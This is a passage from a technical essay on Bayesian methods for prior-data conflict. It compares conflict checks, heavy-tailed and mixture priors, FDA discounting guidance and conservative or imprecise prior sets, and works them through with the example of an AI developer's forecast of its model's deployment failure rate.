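As a prior becomes wider, almost any count becomes compatible with it. Evans and Moshonov show that their P-value for a normal mean tends to 1 as the prior's variance grows without limit. They don't regard this as a flaw, because data can't contradict a prior that carries no information. They propose that a prior should be called noninformative only if no data could conflict with it.

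(The divergence check doesn't always respect this. With a uniform prior and 100 trials, none of which fail, one version of it gives a P-value of 2/101, or about 0.02. Nott and colleagues concede that this seems strange.)

The reply is statistically sound, but it leaves a loophole if the check is meant to hold a company to its forecast, because a vaguer estimate is harder to contradict. A gamma(0.1, 0.1) prior has the same mean of 1 as the developer's, but with it six detections would have a P-value of 0.055 and pass. To use that prior, the developer would have had to acknowledge before launch a 5% chance of a rate above 6, instead of one in 12,500. Passing the check with such a vague estimate doesn't show that a company forecasts well, so anyone relying on the estimate should ask for its upper range as well as its mean.

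Precise priors have the opposite problem. With enough exposure, a very precise prior will fail the test unless it is almost exactly right. Suppose a developer who knows the failure rate well uses a gamma(400, 400) prior, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and then sees 480 detections over an effective exposure of 400. The P-value is about 0.005, but the observed rate is 1.2 rather than 1, a difference that may not matter in practice.

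Evans and Moshonov answer this by distinguishing statistical significance from practical significance. The analyst chooses δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and compares the conclusions from the original prior with those from a noninformative one. If they differ by less than δ, the analyst can ignore the conflict. In the last example, the posterior mean is 1.1 and the data-only estimate is 1.2, so a developer who chose δ = 0.25 could ignore the conflict.

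That reasoning does not apply to the original example, because its posterior mean and data-only estimate differ by 3.3 failures per 10 million conversations. Nor does it apply to the Beta(5, 20) example, where the most probable failure rate after nine failures in ten trials is 0.39 under the posterior, compared with 0.9 under a uniform prior. Evans and Moshonov give a formula for the largest gap that any result could produce in this setting. Under that formula, 437 trials would be needed to guarantee a gap of no more than 0.05.

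### What to do after a failed check

Evans and Moshonov think simply adjusting the prior until the conflict disappears is hard to justify scientifically, and they prefer collecting more data. For an AI developer, that can mean a long wait while more real users experience failures.

Nott and colleagues (2019) recommend finding out why the conflict occurred. In their example, the prior is based on an earlier experiment whose results turn out to have been misreported. Replacing that prior is fine, even though the new data prompted the investigation. A developer might similarly discover that the pre-release tests used the wrong system instructions. Nott and colleagues also think a conflict is worth investigating when there is enough data to outweigh the prior and the final estimate is safe, because the conflict shows that the people who set up the model misunderstood something. A developer who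 doesn't find the faulty reasoning may use it again for the next release.

If the developer finds no explanation, they can switch to a weaker prior chosen before launch. In a 2011 version of this method, Michael Evans and Gun Ho Jang call a prior weakly informative relative to the original if it would conflict with the data less often when the original is right, and they measure the reduction as a percentage. The analyst ranks several such priors in advance, from strongest to weakest, and after a failed check tries them in order until one passes.

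Here is a possible line for the running example. All three priors have a mean of 1, and the cut-off is 5%.

| Prior | Smallest count that fails | Chance of failing if gamma(2, 2) is right | P-value at six detections | Posterior mean after six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gamma(2, 2) | 4 | 4.5% | 0.007 | 2.7 |
| gamma(1, 1) | 5 | 1.8% | 0.016 | 3.5 |
| gamma(0.1, 0.1) | 7 | 0.3% | 0.055 | 5.5 |

The second prior would produce about 61% fewer conflicts than the first, and the third about 94% fewer. Six detections rule out the first two, so the developer uses the third and gets an estimate of 5.5, roughly twice what Bayes' rule gave with the original prior.

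Chakraborty, Nott and Evans (2022), in *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference*, suggest using the weaker prior only as an alternative analysis, to see how far the conclusions depend on the choice of prior. The developer would then publish both 2.7 and 5.5. Two figures that far apart are probably more useful to a regulator than either alone. According to Penn, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance similarly asks drug companies to show that a trial's conclusions hold under other reasonable priors.

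Choosing the priors in advance prevents the developer from picking a convenient one later. Nott and colleagues accept that the final prior still depends on the data, but only very weakly. The dependence is stronger in this example. Three detections leave the original prior in place and give an estimate of 1.7, four give 2.5, and five give 4.6. The estimate nearly triples with two more detections because the developer discards a whole prior each time the P-value crosses an arbitrary threshold.

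A subjective Bayesian would also object that if the developer announces a rule for switching priors, an opponent can use it to bet against the developer. The developer could prevent this by quoting odds before launch that already allow for the switch, but that means giving the weaker priors some probability from the start.

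## Third view: build the possibility of error into the prior

On the third view, the developer allows for a badly wrong estimate in the prior itself, and so needs no rule for switching priors.

The two common ways to do this are to use a single prior whose density falls off slowly at high failure rates, or to average the original prior with a much wider one.

### How tail weight settles a conflict

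The idea goes back to leading subjective Bayesians. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace it to a 1961 paper by de Finetti on outliers and to Lindley, who suggested in 1968 that heavy-tailed distributions would make conclusions less sensitive to anomalies than normal distributions do. In 1973 Philip Dawid established conditions under which an outlier loses all its influence as it moves away from the other information, and in 1979 Anthony O'Hagan published conditions that are easier to check. The same reasoning works in reverse, so a prior far from the data loses its influence instead.

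In Gelman's example, the prior is centred on 0 and the estimate is 10. With two normal distributions, the posterior mean is 5. If a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom replaces the normal prior, the posterior mean is about 9.5. With an estimate of 100, the normal prior would give 50 and the Student prior about 99.95. The normal density falls so steeply that it is far higher at 9 than at 10, and at 99 than at 100, which pulls the posterior mean towards 0. The Student density is almost flat that far out, so the posterior mean stays close to the estimate.

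If the data had been heavy-tailed and the prior normal, the posterior would have stayed near the prior. When the two sources conflict, the one with the heavier tail has less influence on the posterior. Variance determines how much weight each source gets when they roughly agree, but it is a poor guide to which will dominate in a conflict, because that depends on the tails.

Andrade and O'Hagan measure tail weight with a concept called regular variation. A density f is regularly varying if, for every positive t,

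f(tx)/f(x) → t^(−r) as x → ∞

In other words, the density behaves like a power of x once x is large. If r = 4, each further doubling of x divides the density by about 16. A gamma density isn't regularly varying. With gamma(2, 2), doubling the failure rate from 5 to 10 divides the density by about 11,000, and doubling it from 10 to 20 divides the density by about 240 million.

They call the exponent r the credence of the source, extending a term that O'Hagan introduced in 1990. The higher a source's credence, the thinner its tail and the harder it is to outweigh. Light-tailed distributions such as the normal and the gamma have infinite credence. When several observations agree, their credences add up, so a group of outliers is harder to dismiss than a single outlier.

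Andrade and O'Hagan's main theorem is about scale parameters, such as a standard deviation, which stretch or compress a whole distribution. For these parameters, the outweighed source of information always keeps some influence. Their example estimates a standard deviation from four observations (1, 2, 2 and 4) and a fifth that grows without limit. Under a normal model, the estimate also grows without limit. Under a Student model, it levels off at 4.76, compared with 2.69 without the fifth observation. They call this partial rejection. It happens because a scale parameter multiplies. Adding 5 to a huge number barely changes a power of it, whereas doubling the number changes the power by a fixed factor, which stays in the posterior.

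The theorem does not apply directly to the developer's count, even though a failure rate is also a positive quantity, because changing the mean of a Poisson distribution does not simply rescale it. Raising the mean from 1 to 100 multiplies the standard deviation by only 10. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of such theorems and warn that they fall well short of covering the complicated models used in practice. The Poisson case is short enough to work out here.

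### A heavy-tailed prior for a failure count

Suppose the prior density at high failure rates is proportional to λ^−(1+c), for some positive c. The probability of a rate above λ is then proportional to λ^−c. A fairly natural way for the developer to choose c is to judge how much less likely a rate above 20 is than a rate above 10. If it is one-eighth as likely, c is 3.

The Poisson likelihood of K detections is proportional to λ^K × e^(−Eλ). It peaks at K/E, and its width relative to that peak is about 1/√K. When K is large, nearly all of the likelihood lies at rates where the power law describes the prior. The prior still prefers lower rates, but only by a power of the rate, while the likelihood penalises them exponentially as K grows. The posterior density is therefore close to

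λ^−(1+c) × λ^K × e^(−Eλ) = λ^(K−c−1) × e^(−Eλ)

which is a gamma(K − c, E) density. Its mean is

(K − c)/E

The data-only estimate is K/E, so the prior's influence shrinks to the equivalent of leaving c detected failures out of the count. This is still partial rejection, but its relative effect on the estimate shrinks as the count rises. Under the gamma prior, the ratio of the estimate to K/E instead approaches a fixed limit of E/(b + E).

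An example is the prior with density 12λ/(1 + λ)^5, which has a mean of 1, like gamma(2, 2), and a tail with c = 3. The developer could arrive at it by keeping the gamma(2, b) form but giving b a gamma(3, 1) distribution instead of a fixed value. *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data* (2019) similarly gives the scale its own distribution, because with a fixed scale the estimate keeps pulling large counts towards the prior mean.

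A lognormal prior, under which the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed, falls between the two. The table uses an effective exposure of 1 and a lognormal prior with the same mean and variance as gamma(2, 2).

| Detected failures | Posterior mean, gamma(2, 2) | Posterior mean, lognormal | Posterior mean, power tail (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
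| 60 | 20.7 | 49.9 | 57.1 |
| 600 | 200.7 | 583.8 | 597.0 |

The formula (K − c)/E is very accurate at 60 detections but not at six, where it gives 3 instead of 4.1. At rates of 3 or 4, this prior does not yet follow its power law closely.

The lognormal's behaviour follows from the same argument. If the log rate has mean μ and variance σ², the lognormal density falls at any given λ like a power law with

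c = (log λ − μ)/σ²

so c itself grows with the rate, though only logarithmically. The shortfall is about 10 failures at a count of 60 and 16 at a count of 600. It never stops growing, but as a share of the count it shrinks towards zero. The lognormal is not regularly varying, since it eventually falls faster than any power. It belongs to a broader class called subexponential distributions, to which Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, extended this approach to conflict.

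*On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data* requires the last c failures to disappear too, so that the gap between the estimate and the count vanishes as the count grows. It concludes that the prior's tail must then be as heavy as that of an improper prior, meaning one whose total probability is infinite, which corresponds to c = 0 in the formula. A proper prior can just about achieve this if its density falls like 1/(λ × (log λ)^θ) with θ above 1. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, studies tails of this kind and finds that a badly misplaced prior with such a tail loses all its influence, while a Student prior keeps a little. For a developer, the difference is hardly worth pursuing. If the log of the rate is what matters, c failures are negligible at high counts, and *Inference on High-Dimensional Sparse Count Data* (2015) proves that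 certain heavy-tailed priors protect against underestimating the log rate.

Heavy tails also limit the damage from overconfidence. The company that used a gamma(2, 20) prior, with a mean of 0.1, had a posterior mean of only 0.38 after six detections. With the power-tailed prior, scaled down to the same mean of 0.1, the posterior mean would have been 3.2. But Gagnon shows that in regression, a Student prior concentrated tightly enough around a wrong value keeps the posterior near that value, despite the prior's heavy tails.

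The drawback of a heavier-tailed prior is that the developer has to admit before launch that a high rate is more probable. Gamma(2, 2) gives a rate above 6 a probability of one in 12,500, the lognormal about one in 1,150, and the power-tailed prior about one in 96. A developer should not use a prior if they find the probability it gives absurd, whether too high or too low.

### Mixing two priors

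Many statisticians find it easier to think about two separate possibilities than about the shape of a tail. Either the earlier evidence is relevant to the new model or it isn't. A robust mixture prior expresses this as a weighted average,

(1 − w) × developer's prior + w × wide prior

*Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) proposed such mixtures for drug trials, where data from earlier patients can replace part of a control group. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in an inflammatory disease of the spine whose prior for the placebo group came from eight older trials with 513 patients. After discounting, that prior counted for about as much as 43 patients, while the new trial had only six patients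 on placebo. These were too few to correct the prior if the older trials had been misleading, so Weber and colleagues recommend adding a wide component. They interpret w as the probability that the earlier information is irrelevant.

The data revise the weights through the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the two priors gave to the observed count. With m(K) again standing for the prior predictive probability of K detections,

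Bayes factor = m(K) under the wide prior / m(K) under the developer's prior

and the odds on the wide prior after the count equal the odds before it times the Bayes factor. Each component also updates in the usual way, so the posterior is a new mixture of two gamma distributions.

Suppose the developer had put 90% of the prior weight on gamma(2, 2) and 10% on gamma(1, 0.1), which has a mean of 10 failures per 10 million conversations. For six detections at an effective exposure of 1, the steps are as follows.

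1. Under gamma(2, 2), the probability of six detections is 0.0043.
2. Under gamma(1, 0.1), it is (0.1/1.1) × (1/1.1)^6 = 0.0513.
3. The Bayes factor is 0.0513/0.0043, or about 12.
4. The odds on the wide prior go from 1 to 9 before the count to 12 to 9 after it, which is a weight of 57%.
5. The posterior mean is 2.7 under the first component and 7/1.1 = 6.4 under the second. Weighted by 43% and 57%, they average 4.8.

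The next table repeats this for other counts and adds the power-tailed prior for comparison.

| Detected failures | Bayes factor for the wide prior | Weight on the wide prior | Posterior mean, mixture | Posterior mean, power tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 20% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 36% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
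| 6 | 12 | 57% | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 70 | 89% | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 423 | 98% | 9.9 | 7.6 |

When the count is low, the mixture gives almost the same estimate as gamma(2, 2) alone, with a posterior mean after one detection of 1.02 instead of 1. When the count is high, the original estimate has almost no influence on the posterior. Lindley's objection to significance tests doesn't apply here, because an improbable result shifts the Bayes factor against the original estimate only to the extent that the result was more probable under the alternative.

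However, a developer that uses the mixture to allow for error in its estimate can't still announce an expected rate of 1. The mixture's mean before launch is 1.9, nearly twice the original estimate, and it gives a 5.5% probability to a rate above 6.

A mixture of two gamma distributions isn't strictly heavy-tailed, because its far tail falls exponentially, like that of its wider component. With 600 detections, the mixture gives a posterior mean of 546, which is 91% of the data-only estimate. From about 43 detections upwards, the power-tailed prior gives an estimate closer to the data, but for the counts a developer is likely to face, the mixture responds faster.

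The mixture's estimate may even respond too fast. Between five and eight detections, it rises by about 1.4 per detection, while the data-only estimate rises by only 1. In *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, Holzhauer and Weber criticise robust mixtures because they go rather abruptly from trusting the historical data to discarding them, and may do badly when it is unclear whether there is a conflict. Their example uses Poisson rates to model heart attacks and similar events in trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Patients in the control groups had 0.013 events per year, compared with 0.009 in older trials, which is the sort of moderate discrepancy that causes this problem.

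Their alternative adds a random shift to the log of the rate. The shift has a double-exponential distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero but has long tails. With their scale of 0.5, adding the shift to a lognormal prior produces a density that falls like λ^−3, which is a power tail with c = 2 in the terms used above. The estimate then moves away from the historical data gradually. The choice of method made little difference for rosiglitazone because there were plenty of new data. Holzhauer and Weber expect it to matter most when historical data are abundant and new data are scarce, as they would be for a developer with six detections.

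The mean can also hide how far apart the two components are. After seven detections, the mixture's posterior has two low peaks, one near a rate of 3 and one near 6, so the developer should report the weights along with the mean.

### When the wide prior is too wide

It would be a mistake for a cautious developer to choose gamma(1, 0.001) instead of gamma(1, 0.1) as the alternative in order to assume as little as possible. Under that prior, the probability of exactly six detections is 0.00099, less than a quarter of the 0.0043 under gamma(2, 2). The Bayes factor is 0.23, so six detections now count in favour of the original estimate. The weight on the wide prior falls from 10% to about 3%, and the posterior mean is 2.8, almost the same as it would be without the wide component.

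The reason is that gamma(1, 0.001) spreads its probability over thousands of possible counts and gives each of them very little. Its mean is 1,000 failures per 10 million conversations, and it puts 90% probability on a rate above 100. This is a strong prediction of a high failure rate, and it conflicts with the six detections. Letting b shrink towards zero makes the conflict worse, because the Bayes factor goes to zero for any count.

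In the second view's test, six detections had a P-value of 0.007, and the estimate failed. With a vague enough alternative, the same six detections support the estimate by more than four to one. This disagreement is known as Lindley's paradox. Both calculations are correct. The test measures how surprising the count is under gamma(2, 2), while the Bayes factor compares how well gamma(2, 2) and the alternative predicted it.

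The table below varies only the wide prior and keeps its initial weight at 10%.

| Wide prior | Its mean | Weight after six detections | Posterior mean after six | Detections needed for it to outweigh gamma(2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gamma(1, 1) | 1 | 17% | 2.8 | 12 |
| gamma(1, 0.1) | 10 | 57% | 4.8 | 6 |
| gamma(1, 0.01) | 100 | 20% | 3.5 | 8 |
| gamma(1, 0.001) | 1,000 | 3% | 2.8 | 10 |

A wide prior works best when it reflects the errors developers actually make, and the record of past forecasts is the natural guide to those. It has to differ enough from the original prior to offer an alternative, but if it is too vague, it will rarely receive more posterior weight than the original. The second view could use a very vague prior as a fallback because that prior only had to produce an estimate after the original had failed. In a mixture, its weight also depends on how well it predicts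 the data compared with the original.

A company could exploit this by making the alternative vaguer, rather than the estimate as in the second view's loophole. This would look modest to anyone who didn't compute the Bayes factor.

### Choosing the weight and the wide prior

Recent guidance comes mainly from drug trials. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of trials with 20 new patients per group and 15 earlier ones, varying the weight, centre, spread and shape of the wide component. It advises against choosing any of the four in isolation, because all of them affected the results and they interacted.

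The usual recommendation is to make the vague component wide enough that it carries only about as much information as one observation. Weru and colleagues accept this as a starting point and confirm that going wider is dangerous. When the earlier data were moderately misleading, a very vague component left most of the weight on those data. But a component as informative as one patient can be too influential when the trial is small, which is when people most want to borrow data.

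The centre of the wide component matters more than many users realise. When that component was normal and centred on the earlier data, the chance of declaring a useless drug effective eventually rose to 100% as those data became more misleading. Two changes removed this problem over the range studied. One was to replace the normal with a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, which caused slightly more errors under moderate conflict. The other was to centre the component on the new data. This uses the data twice, to set the prior and then to update it, although the simulations showed no bad consequences. For the developer, it would mean choosing a wide prior with a mean of 6 after seeing six detections. The Bayes factor would rise only from 12.0 to 13.3, a small gain for giving up a prior fixed in advance.

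The weight should reflect how plausible it is that the old evidence applies to the new case. Weru and colleagues cite a proof that giving an uncertain weight its own probability distribution leads to the same inference about the rate as fixing the weight at its mean. They suggest a tipping-point analysis, which finds the weight at which the conclusion changes. After six detections, the wide prior outweighs the original if its starting weight was at least 7.7%. A developer who launched a model with a new architecture and new training methods would struggle to argue that the old evidence had less than a 7.7% chance of being irrelevant. This might be easier to argue for a minor update.

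Robust priors don't help if the count itself is misleading. Gagnon explicitly assumes that the data model is right and the data trustworthy, and robust priors for the failure rate generally depend on that assumption. Suppose the monitors actually catch 60% of failures and the true rate is 1. Gamma(2, 2) alone gives an estimate of 2.7 and the mixture gives 4.8, so the robust prior is further from the truth. The conflict is real, but the mixture discounts the pre-release estimate when the error is in the assumed detection rate. By the logic of credence, a developer who doubts the detection rate as much as the pre-release estimate should express that doubt in the model too.

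### What the FDA asks of drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem when a company wants to use earlier evidence to support a new approval. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft published in January, uses Evans and Moshonov's definition of prior-data conflict and has a section on discounting, which means reducing the influence of earlier evidence.

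The draft gives the example of a drug already tested in adults. Without discounting, the adult results could meet the criterion for success in children before any child had enrolled, and would often overwhelm the results of the children's trial. The FDA regards that as inconsistent with the real uncertainty about the drug in children. An estimate based on a long record of earlier AI models could similarly overwhelm early deployment data.

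Static discounting reduces the earlier evidence by a fixed amount. In a power prior, for example, each earlier patient might count as half a new one. Halving the developer's gamma(2, 2) gives gamma(1, 1), the first fallback in the second view. The weight on the data rises from a third to a half, but the developer still fixes that weight before counting any failures.

Dynamic discounting depends on how well the old and new data agree, and robust mixtures are one of the FDA's examples. The draft says that dynamic methods can protect against prior-data conflict and often perform better, but require more choices. For mixtures, it names the weight as the main difficulty. It does not recommend a figure. Instead it asks companies to do several things that an AI developer could copy:

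- fix the prior and the discounting method in advance, and justify both
- simulate what would happen under various degrees of conflict
- state how much information the prior contains, for instance as an equivalent number of patients
- report any conflict afterwards, with results under other reasonable priors.

On the third point, the developer's estimate counted for twice as much as 100 million real conversations, which few readers would guess from "gamma(2, 2)".

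The last request matters most in the worked example, because the answer depends heavily on a weight that nobody can measure. With gamma(1, 0.1) as the wide prior, giving it an initial weight of 1% produces a posterior mean of 3.1 after six detections, 5% produces 4.1, 10% produces 4.8 and 30% produces 5.8. The developer chooses the weight and wants the lowest estimate, and it could defend any of these weights.

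## Fourth view: report what holds under every reasonable prior

On the fourth view, the developer shouldn't have to pick a weight, as they do on the third view, where the answer depends on that choice. Instead, they state only what they can defend, consider every prior that fits those statements, and report the conclusions that hold under all of those priors.

Test results and experience with earlier models can justify a developer's statement that "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is below our target", but they can't justify the exact curve of a gamma distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that people who have to supply a complete prior end up adding assumptions they can't justify. These assumptions do little harm when there is plenty of data, but they can determine the answer when there are few failures.

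*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) gives an example with four redundant components and 36 recorded failures. A single component failed in 35 of these, and two failed together in the other. The estimated share of failures that would disable all four components was 0.1% under one published prior and 2.5% under a uniform one.

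### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference fixes a few statements about the prior and finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars, where the unknown rate is the probability of a fatal accident per mile. Their assessor makes two statements:

- with probability θ, the rate is at or below an engineering goal ε
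- the rate is certainly no lower than some tiny floor, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

After k fatalities in n miles, the assessor wants to know how confident they can be that the fatality rate is at most p, the bound a regulator requires. Infinitely many priors fit the two statements. Zhao and colleagues prove in three steps that the worst of them, the one that gives the least confidence in the bound, puts all its weight on two rates.

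1. For any permitted prior, there is another that gives the same answer and has only three lumps of probability: one at or below ε, one between ε and p, and one above p.
2. Probability between ε and p helps the claim, so the worst prior has none there and moves it above p.
3. The lump below ε goes wherever it makes the data least probable, at a rate x₁. The lump above p goes wherever it makes the data most probable, at a rate x₃.

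Writing L(x) for the likelihood of the data at rate x, the lowest confidence that any permitted prior can give is

θ × L(x₁) / [θ × L(x₁) + (1 − θ) × L(x₃)]

If p is lower than ε, the lowest confidence is zero no matter how far the cars drive, because the assessor has not said how probable such low rates are.

### Results for self-driving cars

In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that aims for a rate 100 times lower and wants 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A company that was 90% confident of meeting its goal before road testing would need 69 million miles without a fatality. One that was 10% confident would need 476 million. An earlier RAND Corporation study arrived at 275 million using classical statistics, which does not account for prior confidence.

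The conservative method therefore does not always require the most miles, but after a fatality it requires many more than a uniform prior does. After one fatality, the company that began with 90% confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to show a rate below 0.41 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.2 billion under a uniform prior. After 43 fatalities, it would need 79 billion miles to show a rate below 0.87, compared with 6.4 billion under the uniform prior.

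Zhao and colleagues also ask how much the record of an old version says about a new one, which matters to any AI developer who relies on earlier models. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles. If it is 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the 69 million it would need to assess the new version from scratch. (Starting from scratch, the company can use its 90% confidence that the new version meets the goal. In the two-version calculation, it claims only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.)

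Even an excellent record for the old version can eventually become a disadvantage. If the company has some doubt about the new version, then under the worst prior, the record is excellent because the old version was nearly perfect, and the new one isn't.

### Cautious priors that give optimistic answers

Zhao and colleagues show that using one very pessimistic prior for every question can produce optimistic answers, because the worst prior depends on the question.

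Suppose our developer is 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 and then detects no failures at an effective exposure of 1. Among the priors that fit this belief, the one with the highest expected rate after the count puts the remaining 10% at a rate of about 2.04. Under that prior, the developer would be 96% sure that the rate is below 1.5. Moving that 10% to just above 1.5 lowers the figure to 94%, because a count of zero is more probable at that rate than at 2.04. A developer who needed 95% confidence would therefore meet the requirement only under the first prior.

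Leaving out detail can have the same effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or raising a false alarm. The assessor has a floor for the two failure rates combined but not for each separately. If the records show only that a failure occurred, the assessor can regain the lost confidence after enough successes. If they also show which kind of failure it was, confidence falls to zero and never recovers, because the assessor's statements left open the possibility that a good monitor would practically never fail in that way.

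With a floor for each kind of failure, recovery is possible but slow. After about 900 billion successes and one failure, the monitor needed about 10 trillion more successes, roughly a thousand times as many as it needed when the calculation ignored the kind of failure. For an assessor who doesn't know the kinds, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the answer for every possible split and using the lowest. A developer who adds dangerous instructions and false reports into a single count should do the same.

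### Six detections again

Now suppose our developer states only that they are 90% sure the rate is at most 1 failure per 10 million conversations. This is more confident than the gamma(2, 2) prior, which gives that range a probability of 59%.

With an effective exposure of 1, the likelihood λ^K × e^(−λ) peaks at a rate of K, so that is the least favourable place for the remaining 10%. For the 90%, start with the most favourable place, which is a rate of exactly 1. After four detections, the confidence that the rate is at most 1 is

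0.9 × 1⁴ × e^(−1) / [0.9 × 1⁴ × e^(−1) + 0.1 × 4⁴ × e^(−4)] = 0.331/(0.331 + 0.469) = 41%

After six, the second term in the denominator grows to 11.6 and the confidence drops to 3%.

This is generous to the developer, because the 90% could be anywhere from zero to 1. In the worst case, it all lies at the lowest permitted rate, where detections are least probable. If the developer hasn't ruled out a rate of zero, the prior could put the whole 90% at exactly zero. One confirmed failure would then rule out that part of the prior, leaving only the other 10% and reducing the developer's confidence to zero. The developer therefore needs to set a minimum rate above zero.

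| Detected failures | 90% placed at a rate of 1 | Worst case, floor of 0.5 | Worst case, floor of 0.1 | Worst case, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 88% | 69% | 0% |
| 2 | 86% | 72% | 13% | 0% |
| 3 | 71% | 34% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 41% | 7% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.8% | below 0.01% | 0% |
| 6 | 3% | 0.07% | below 0.01% | 0% |

The floor also needs evidence. Salako and Muhammad suggest setting it at the best performance comparable systems have achieved, and lowering it, to zero if necessary, when an assessor is unwilling to rule out failure rates below it. An AI developer could use the lowest failure rate any earlier model has reached, if the new model is similar enough.

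The developer can instead specify how the prior probability is spread over rates below the target. Suppose the developer splits the 90% into 40% below 0.5 and 50% between 0.5 and 1. The worst prior can still put the 40% at a rate of zero, but it must put the 50% at a rate of at least 0.5. Without any floor, the guaranteed confidence is then 80% after one detection and 4% after four.

If a developer detects no failures, the guaranteed confidence in the original target stays at 90%, because all the prior probability could lie at or just above a rate of 1. But the same count does support 96% confidence in a looser target, a rate of at most 2.

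These figures are all lower limits, and the upper limit is uninformative. A prior with its 10% at a rate of 1,000 also fits the developer's statement. With that prior, six detections would leave the developer practically certain that the rate is at most 1, because so few detections would be extremely unlikely at a rate of 1,000. The third view's mixture had the same problem when its wide prior was too wide. A single statement about the prior therefore allows any confidence from 0% to nearly 100%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish conservatism, which concerns only the worst answer, from robustness, which concerns the gap between the worst and the best. To narrow the gap, the developer has to restrict the shape of the prior as well.

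### Sets of conjugate priors

One way to do that is to keep the gamma family and allow a range of parameter values. Gamma priors are conjugate to Poisson counts, meaning the posterior is also a gamma distribution. Troffaes and colleagues describe each gamma prior by its mean v and a learning parameter u, the effective exposure at which the data count for as much as the prior. In the notation used so far, v = a/b and u = b, so the developer's gamma(2, 2) prior has v = 1 and u = 2.

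Suppose the developer can defend only a prior mean between 0.5 and 1.5. With u fixed at 2, the posterior mean after six detections lies between 2.3 and 3. This range would be 0.67 wide after any count, so its width gives the developer no sign of a conflict. Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin solved this problem in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* (2009) by letting u vary as well as the prior mean. They aimed to produce cautious inferences "if, and only if, caution is needed".

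Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, give a formula for the width of the posterior range in yes-or-no trials, and the same algebra works for counts. With prior means from v₁ to v₂ and learning parameters from u₁ to u₂, it is

width = u₂(v₂ − v₁)/(u₂ + E) + D × E(u₂ − u₁)/[(u₁ + E)(u₂ + E)]

where D is the distance from the data-only estimate K/E to the nearest permitted prior mean. The first term shrinks as exposure grows. The second is zero when the data agree with the prior and increases with the conflict. If u is fixed, u₂ − u₁ is zero and the second term disappears.

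| Detected failures | Posterior mean, u fixed at 2 | Posterior mean, u from 1 to 4 | Width with u varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.2 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.3 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 2.3 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 1.6 to 3.8 | 2.15 |

After six detections, the range is more than twice its starting width of 1. The developer now has a less precise estimate of the rate than before launch, which seems right when two sources of information disagree this much. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) has a milder example with component lifetimes, in which two surprising observations move the range but leave it about as wide as before. Walter and Coolen go on to design a roughly boat-shaped set that also gives a narrower range when the prior and data agree especially well.

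However, the range after six detections doesn't include the data-only estimate of 6 or the third view's estimates of 4.1 and 4.8. Every prior in the set is a gamma distribution, so even an extreme count moves each estimate only a fixed fraction of the way from the prior mean to the data-only estimate, here between a fifth and a half. The developer can detect a conflict from the width of the range, but the upper end isn't a safe upper limit on the rate.

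### Density ratio classes

*Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025) uses a set of priors that isn't limited to one family. The developer draws a lower curve and an upper curve. Any curve that fits between them, rescaled to a total probability of one, is a permitted prior. This set is called a density ratio class because the two curves limit how much more probable one rate can be than another. It excludes priors made of isolated lumps, such as the worst cases above.

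As an example, let the lower curve be half the gamma(2, 2) density and the upper curve the gamma(1, 0.5) density, which has a mean of 2. The upper curve is higher at every rate, and the area under it is twice as large. The lowest probability that any permitted prior gives to a claim about the rate is

(lower area where the claim is true) / (lower area where it is true + upper area where it is false)

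Swapping "lower" and "upper" gives the highest probability. To update the whole class, the developer multiplies both curves by the likelihood and applies the same formula.

Across the priors in the class, the probability of a rate of at most 1 ranges from 33% to 66% before launch and from 0.1% to 1.3% after six detections. The developer can therefore report that, under every prior in the class, the model has very probably missed a target of 1. The probability of a rate of at most 2.4 ranges from 3% to 64% after the six detections, so the developer should not claim that the model has met or missed that target.

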